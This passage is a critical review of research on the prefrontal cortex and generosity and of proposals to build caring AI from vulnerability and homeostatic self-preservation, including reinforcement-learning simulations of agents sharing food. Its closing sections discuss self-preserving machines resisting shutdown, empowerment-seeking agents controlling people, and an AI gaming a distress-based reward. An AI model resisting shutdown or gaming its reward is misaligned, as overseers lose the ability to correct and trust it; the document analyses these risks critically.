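Zinchenko, Savelo and Klucharev came closest to a replication in *Role of the prefrontal cortex in prosocial and self-maximization motivations* (2021). They gave 46 people theta burst stimulation over either the right DLPFC or the same visual control area. Everyone then played both the Dictator Game and a "generosity game", in which your own share is 6 units no matter how much you give the other person.

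They reasoned that if the DLPFC restrains an intuitive urge to be generous, disrupting it should raise giving in both games. If it restrains selfishness, disruption should lower giving in the Dictator Game and make no difference in the generosity game, where there is little selfishness to restrain. The results were mixed. In the Dictator Game, the DLPFC group gave 4.99 units on average and the control group gave 4.63. In the generosity game, the averages were 7.31 and 7.55, not a significant difference.

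In HSE University's *Cortex suppression resolves motivation conflict in favor of prosociality*, Zinchenko suggested that the DLPFC is involved only when self-interest and generosity conflict. That makes sense if the DLPFC restrains costly giving, since there is nothing to restrain when giving costs nothing.

But the Dictator Game effect is tiny. The difference of 0.36 units was worth about ten US cents, an increase of 8% rather than 36%. The p-value of less than 0.0001 is also misleading. Each participant made 264 decisions in the Dictator Game, and the test treated every decision as independent, as if each group contained 6,072 people instead of 23, so one habitually generous person would count 264 times. Comparing people rather than decisions would give a much less certain result, and might well show no effect. Zinchenko and colleagues had chosen their sample size assuming that the effect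 would be as large as in Christov-Moore's experiment. They also stimulated a spot about two centimetres from the original one, so a weaker effect doesn't necessarily count against the original finding.

Studies using weak electric currents have also had mixed results. Ruff and colleagues (2013) found that dampening the right lateral prefrontal cortex increased voluntary giving and that boosting it reduced giving, which is consistent with Christov-Moore's findings. But when the recipient could punish stingy offers, the same area seemed to promote giving. *Modulating the Activity of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex by Anodal tDCS* (2016) reports that boosting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex did not significantly change Dictator Game offers.

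### Pooling the stimulation studies

*Causal role of right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for norm-guided social decision making* (Christian and Soutschek, 2022) combined ten papers on magnetic stimulation of the right DLPFC, with 358 participants in total. The analysis is also a chapter of Christian's doctoral thesis, *Causal Roles of the Prefrontal Cortex and Temporo-Parietal Junction* (2023). Across all the games, disruption had no significant effect on whether people behaved selfishly or followed norms of fairness. The analysis had only about a 30% chance of detecting an overall effect, so this result alone is weak evidence that there isn't one.

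The results are more informative when split by type of game. When people were responding to someone else's behaviour or faced possible punishment, disruption made them more selfish by 0.86 standard deviations. When they were giving to someone who could not respond, the average effect was 0.12 standard deviations in the generous direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.15, which is compatible with a large increase in generosity, a large decrease, or no effect.

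That second estimate was based on only four results. Two of them, Christov-Moore's and one from Maier and colleagues (2018), showed more giving after disruption, and both used theta burst stimulation. The other two showed less giving and used one pulse per second. Zinchenko's experiment, which came too late for the analysis, also used theta burst and found more giving.

Theta burst might be better at disrupting the DLPFC. But Christian and Soutschek note evidence that it can either raise or lower the excitability of brain tissue, depending on the settings. If it raised activity in the DLPFC, Christov-Moore's result would mean nearly the reverse of what the paper concluded, with a more active DLPFC making people more generous. Recording brain activity after the stimulation would have helped settle this.

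Christian and Soutschek suggest that the DLPFC brings fairness norms and other people's expectations into a decision, rather than always restraining one kind of impulse. That would explain why disrupting it has different effects in different games, but with so few studies it is easy to find an explanation that fits.

A larger meta-analysis, *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?*, casts doubt on nearly all of this. It covers 81 effects from 33 papers, some from magnetic stimulation and some from electrical. Before correction for publication bias, dampening the right DLPFC made people more selfish and exciting it made them less so, the opposite of Christov-Moore's finding. But there was strong evidence that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. After correcting for this, the data favoured no effect over some effect by about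 four to one. This is only moderate evidence, and it applies to the usual view that the DLPFC restrains selfishness as much as to Christov-Moore's. The 2017 experiment was small and found a large effect, and these corrections are designed to discount such results.

### Do people give more when they don't stop to think?

Christov-Moore and colleagues also claimed more broadly that people's primary drive towards strangers may be to share, and that acting selfishly requires control. Researchers can test this without magnetic brain stimulation. If this is true, people should give more when they have to decide quickly, or when another task, such as remembering a string of digits, takes up their attention. Like the 2016 imaging study, the paper cited the 2014 experiment in which people gave more under mental load.

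That result hasn't held up well. Across 60 experiments with 12,574 participants, pushing people towards intuition changed giving by an average of −0.015 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Mental load alone raised giving by 0.02 standard deviations and time pressure lowered it by 0.03, but neither effect was significant. Thirteen of the experiments had a significant result, eight towards selfishness and five towards generosity.

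The evidence once looked better for cooperation, where several people can each give something up to benefit the group. David Rand's *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and supported the idea that intuition favours cooperation. A later analysis of 82 experiments found a weaker effect, which depended entirely on six experiments in which people were told to rely on emotion rather than reason. People given that instruction may do what they think an emotional person would do.

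Rand's theory is that people intuitively do what usually benefits them in daily life, where those they treat well can return the favour. Deliberation lets them notice that an anonymous, one-off game is different and that they can keep the money. Disrupting prefrontal cortex could then raise offers by stopping people from noticing this, so Rand's explanation also doesn't require any increase in resonance. Drawing on another meta-analysis, Capraro (2024) proposes in *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* that people internalise heuristics for self-preservation, which is even further from the idea of a generous default.

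These methods are crude. An earlier version of Capraro's review, *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019), points out that people under time pressure can still deliberate while they read the instructions, and that limits of five to ten seconds may be too long to isolate intuition. Christov-Moore's participants also had time to think, because the researchers explained the game to them during the wait after stimulation. Some people may also be intuitively generous and others intuitively selfish, which would cancel out in an average. Even with these limitations, if most people's first impulse were to share, either time pressure or mental load should make them give noticeably more on average, and neither does.

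## What did Christov-Moore conclude that artificial empathy would need?

In *Preventing antisocial robots*, published in *Science Robotics* after preprints in 2022, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) concluded that artificial agents need affect of their own, and that something must be at stake for them. Many systems can recognise emotions in a face or a message, and some reply with kind words, but nothing happens to the system itself when the person is hurt. Christov-Moore and colleagues compared such systems to sociopaths, who may read other people well and still not care what happens to them.

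### Where the two requirements come from

The first requirement, shared affect, comes from the resonance studies. If people are generous because they partly re-create another person's state, then a machine that only infers that state lacks what leads people to give. The evidence that people give for this reason is relevant but mixed.

The second requirement comes from Man and Damasio (2019). In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they noted that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They proposed giving machines an overriding goal of self-preservation, modelled on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as energy and temperature within the range they need to function. Crable describes how this might work in a University of Southern California article, *Can we prevent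 AI from acting like a sociopath?* The machine would track internal variables that represent its health, and undesired actions would upset their balance while good actions would steady it. Damasio has since received a US patent for the idea.

Man and Damasio were co-authors of the 2023 article, as was Iacoboni, so it combines two research programmes. Self-preservation gives the machine something to lose, and shared affect is supposed to make other people's losses matter to it too. Damasio told Crable that an empathic AI would have to act as if harm to others were happening to itself.

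None of Christov-Moore's human studies tests the second requirement. Every participant had a body that could be hurt, so the studies can't show whether someone without such a body would care less about a needle going into a stranger's hand.

### Are unfeeling machines like sociopaths?

The comparison assumes that sociopaths understand feelings but don't share them. Clinical researchers usually study psychopathy, a closely related diagnosis, and their results are less clear-cut.

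In 2013, Meffert and colleagues scanned people with psychopathy as they watched films of one hand touching another in a loving, dismissive, painful or neutral way. Those with psychopathy responded less than a control group in brain areas involved in movement, emotion and touch, according to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013). When the researchers showed the films again and asked everyone to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy can empathise, but do so less automatically.

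Two of those researchers, Keysers and Gazzola, later distinguished the ability to empathise from the propensity to do so. *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* suggested that propensity might be the best predictor of costly helping. If so, a machine that could share feelings but did so only when asked might still behave badly. That agrees with Christov-Moore's emphasis on reflexive sharing, but it means that a sociopath may be able to empathise and not do it.

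Not every study has found that capacity. Decety, Chen and colleagues (*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, 2013) scanned 121 male prisoners as they looked at pictures of injured hands and feet. The 37 men high in psychopathy responded typically when they imagined the injuries happening to themselves, but atypically when they imagined them happening to someone else. In the second case, the men with the most callous and manipulative traits showed weaker responses in the amygdala and insula. Different instructions may explain some of the difference between the studies, because Decety's team only told the men to imagine the injury happening to another person, while Meffert's team asked people to empathise with what the person felt.

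Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, reached a conclusion closer to Meffert's. They showed unpleasant pictures to 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of them high in psychopathy. Those 15 responded less than the others when simply watching, but all groups had more activity in emotional areas of the brain when told to intensify their feelings. But the study measured responses to unpleasant pictures in general, not specifically to other people's pain. Shane and Groat also noted that Meffert's participants might have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without feeling it. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* likewise calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" because the evidence is purely neural. None of the three experiments tested whether empathising on request made anyone kinder.

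Comparing AI systems with people at all is also a problem. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, accepts that both AI systems and psychopaths lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion, but for different reasons. Psychopaths are sentient and could in principle have these emotions, whereas there isn't enough evidence that AI systems can feel anything.

This difference is a problem for the vulnerability requirement, because people with psychopathy already meet it. They have bodies, can be injured and will die, so they must lack something else. Christov-Moore and colleagues can reply that vulnerability is necessary but not sufficient, since they also require shared affect. Nerantzi also cites a 2016 study in which psychopathic people tolerated more pain, and insensitivity to pain went with indifference to the pain of others. That fits the idea that your own vulnerability matters,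 but it is only a correlation.

Crable suggests that AI may be worse than a human sociopath, who at least fears consequences. But sociopaths are dangerous partly because they want things for themselves, and a system with no interests of its own lacks that motive. Giving it a stake in its own survival would make it more like a sociopath if the shared affect then failed.

### From a mortal agent to a caring one

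In the 2023 argument, vulnerability and shared affect are separate ingredients. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, tried to show how vulnerability could lead to shared affect. They put the argument in terms of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

Christov-Moore and colleagues begin with an agent that is part of its environment, so that events there can change how it senses, decides and moves. Most simulated agents are largely protected from such changes. For example, losing a life in a video game doesn't impair a program's vision. They suggest simulations in which sensors wear out, motors weaken and low energy slows the agent's computation.

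Next, the agent must be able to fail permanently. "Death" here means a state that the agent can never leave, and towards which it drifts unless it makes an effort to avoid it. In ordinary training, the word usually means that the simulation restarts. The authors borrow Heidegger's phrases "being-in-the-world" and "being-towards-death" for the previous condition and this one, though their argument doesn't depend on Heidegger.

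They then say that such an agent has a drive to persist, but this doesn't follow from mortality alone. A toaster can break permanently and does nothing to prevent it. Evolution got rid of organisms that did nothing to stay alive, but the designers of a machine would have to build the drive in or select for it.

An agent that wants to last in an unpredictable world should keep its options open. Researchers measure this as empowerment, roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens later. In a simple world without chance, it comes to

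empowerment = log₂(number of different states the agent can bring about)

An agent that can bring about eight different states has an empowerment of 3 bits. A dead agent can only stay in one state, so it has 0 bits. Maximising empowerment over a long period therefore means avoiding death and situations that leave few options. Christov-Moore and colleagues think it would also push the agent to learn how the world works, because habits suited to one situation fail when conditions change.

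Care for others comes last, and it can arise in two ways. The simpler way is through dependence. Other agents can increase or reduce an agent's options, so the agent benefits from keeping useful partners alive and capable. The second way is through a blurring of the boundary between self and other. An embodied agent doesn't fully control even its own body, so it can't define itself as whatever it controls. If another agent coordinates with it reliably, the two may become so predictable to each other that the first begins to treat the second as part of itself. Christov-Moore and his coauthors see something similar in social animals, which quickly identify with others that copy or synchronise with them.

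Dependence is a weak basis for care, because it lasts only as long as the need. A robot that relies on one technician for repairs has a good reason to keep the technician well, but only until it learns to repair itself. An agent can also keep its options open by controlling people, and a controlled person can be very predictable. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents may restrict others for short-term gain, but argue that in an open-ended world this often backfires by leaving everyone with fewer options. It may not backfire often enough to deter an agent, especially an AI much more powerful than the people around it. They list whether empowerment leads to care as a question for future work.

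### Reflexes or planning?

The 2025 argument also fits poorly with Christov-Moore's earlier work, which held that reflexive sharing drives giving and prefrontal control restrains it. In the 2025 paper, care comes partly from predicting consequences far into the future.

One can hold both views, but then they explain different things. Looking ahead might make people good to those they depend on, while reflexive sharing makes them good to strangers. Giving away money in the Dictator Game doesn't keep any future options open, so an agent that cared only for the reasons in the 2025 argument would keep all $10.

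The blurred self is closer to the old idea of resonance, since both involve copying and synchrony. Christov-Moore and colleagues also mention linking an agent's own equilibrium to others' distress, which is affective empathy, though they don't call it that. However, they don't discuss the conflict with the earlier findings or cite any of the UCLA imaging or stimulation studies.

### Agents that share food

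As evidence that their approach can work, they cited simulations by Yoshida and Man in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). Yoshida and Man published a fuller version in 2025 as *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Man also co-wrote the 2019 and 2023 articles, so the simulations aren't independent support.

The simplest simulation is modeled on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has either high or low energy, and at every step an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low. The Possessor can either eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the simulation resets.

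Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of Possessor. One responded only to its own energy. One could also observe the Partner's energy, which they called cognitive empathy. One couldn't observe it but had its own drive coupled to the Partner's, which they called affective empathy. The last had both. For the coupled agents, the formula was

D = D(Possessor) + w × D(Partner), with w = 0.5

The drive, D, measures how far things are from where they should be, and the agent earns reward by reducing it. The drive is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is high and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when energy is low.

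Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. If the Possessor eats, it stays high and the Partner stays low. If it passes the food, the Partner recovers, but the Possessor runs a 10% risk of going hungry. The average drive after each choice is:

| Possessor's choice | Without coupling | With coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.37 |

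Lower values are better, so the uncoupled Possessor should eat and the coupled one should pass. Looking one step ahead, passing is worthwhile whenever w is above 0.1, which equals the risk of going hungry. If both agents are low, the coupled Possessor does better to eat first (1.55 against 3.02).

The trained agents behaved as this suggests. Possessors coupled to the Partner kept it alive, but those that only observed it rarely did. Possessors that were coupled but couldn't observe the Partner passed food very often, because they couldn't tell when it needed food. Those with both passed food more selectively. Yoshida and Man found the same difference between observing and coupling when the Possessor had to carry food along a five-square corridor, and again when two agents moved freely around a field and could rescue each other.

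The failure of observation alone is unsurprising. Yoshida and Man had already worked out that, without coupling, eating is always the best choice in the simplest simulation. Knowing that the Partner is hungry can't change this if its hunger doesn't affect the reward.

Another experiment removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers generated from its internal state. The Possessor learned to infer its own state from its own expression, then applied the same method to the Partner. This closely resembles the simulation theory of empathy. In the corridor, both agents survived for an average of 342 steps when the Possessor only observed the Partner's decoded state, 2,147 when it was only coupled to that state, and 2,812 when it was coupled to the state and also observed it. The method worked because Yoshida and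 Man gave both agents the same way of turning states into expressions. A robot and a person would not have this similarity unless someone engineered it.

Coupling helped in the corridor even when the decoder was untrained and so roughly random, with average survival of 1,628 steps. Yoshida and Man suspect this is related to energy being continuous in the corridor, but they don't have a full explanation.

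### Do the simulations show that vulnerability leads to care?

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the 2024 results as support for their account of care. The results support the need for shared affect, at least in very simple agents. They give less support to the idea that care grows out of self-preservation, because Yoshida and Man built in the coupling themselves, and self-preserving agents without it let their partners starve.

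The field simulation comes closest to testing the argument from dependence. Either agent can have an accident that leaves it unable to move, and then only the other can save it. A far-sighted agent should keep its partner alive for that reason alone, but uncoupled agents never learned to. The test wasn't entirely fair to the 2025 argument, because these agents weren't far-sighted. Each had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, but the training settings made a reward 100 steps away count for only about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 2,000 steps away count for almost nothing. The simulation also reset after a death, which real mortality must exclude, according to the 2025 paper.

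Yoshida and Man also never tested a Possessor without needs of its own. A Possessor that required no food, and whose only drive was the Partner's hunger, would pass food whenever the Partner was hungry and would never have to choose between feeding itself and feeding the Partner. It would be a caring agent with no vulnerability. The best reply is that the Possessor needed internal states of its own to learn how to read the Partner's, but designers could instead train a decoder on examples from other agents. Vulnerability is therefore a convenient way to learn about need, but perhaps not the only one.

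The 2025 paper also describes an "agent-and-pet" simulation by other researchers, in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a pet could move more. Nobody programmed the agent with an explicit goal of helping. But again, this happened when the pet's states were already part of the agent's representation, so the simulation doesn't explain how an agent would come to include them.

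### Shutdown, favouritism and suffering

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a machine built to preserve itself may not let people switch it off. They argue, however, that a powerful AI with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share our priorities. The simulations they cite did not test either claim. Their theory also makes the problem worse, because permanent shutdown leaves an agent with zero empowerment, the outcome they most want it to avoid. Designers could try to make shutdown seem like sleep, but this would work only if the agent believed someone would wake it.

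Another worry is favouritism. People resonate more with some people than with others, and an AI that copied human empathy might do the same. The 2025 account has a similar problem, because the self is supposed to expand to include agents that are reliable and well coordinated with it. The authors give eldercare as a use for caring machines, but a person with dementia may be neither reliable nor well coordinated with the machine. Direct coupling handles this better, because designers could set w in Yoshida and Man's formula to the same value for everyone. They would still have to decide whose distress counts and how to measure it, and a machine rewarded for reducing visible distress might learn to make people look content instead of helping them.

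*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht and colleagues, argues that language models' expressions of empathy can make people feel understood whether or not the models can really be empathic, a question it leaves open. This is a good reason not to dismiss performed empathy, but Christov-Moore worries about what a system does when its choices can hurt someone. Crable gives the example of an AI that schedules surgery and starts favouring patients with better-paying insurance over those who are most ill, whom a sympathetic message would not help.

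The proposal would create a different problem if it produced a machine that really could suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI developers should avoid both building systems that threaten people and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Although a Possessor doesn't raise the second concern, because its entire inner life is one number, a machine that could suffer would merit moral consideration, and researchers would be creating it partly so that it could be harmed.
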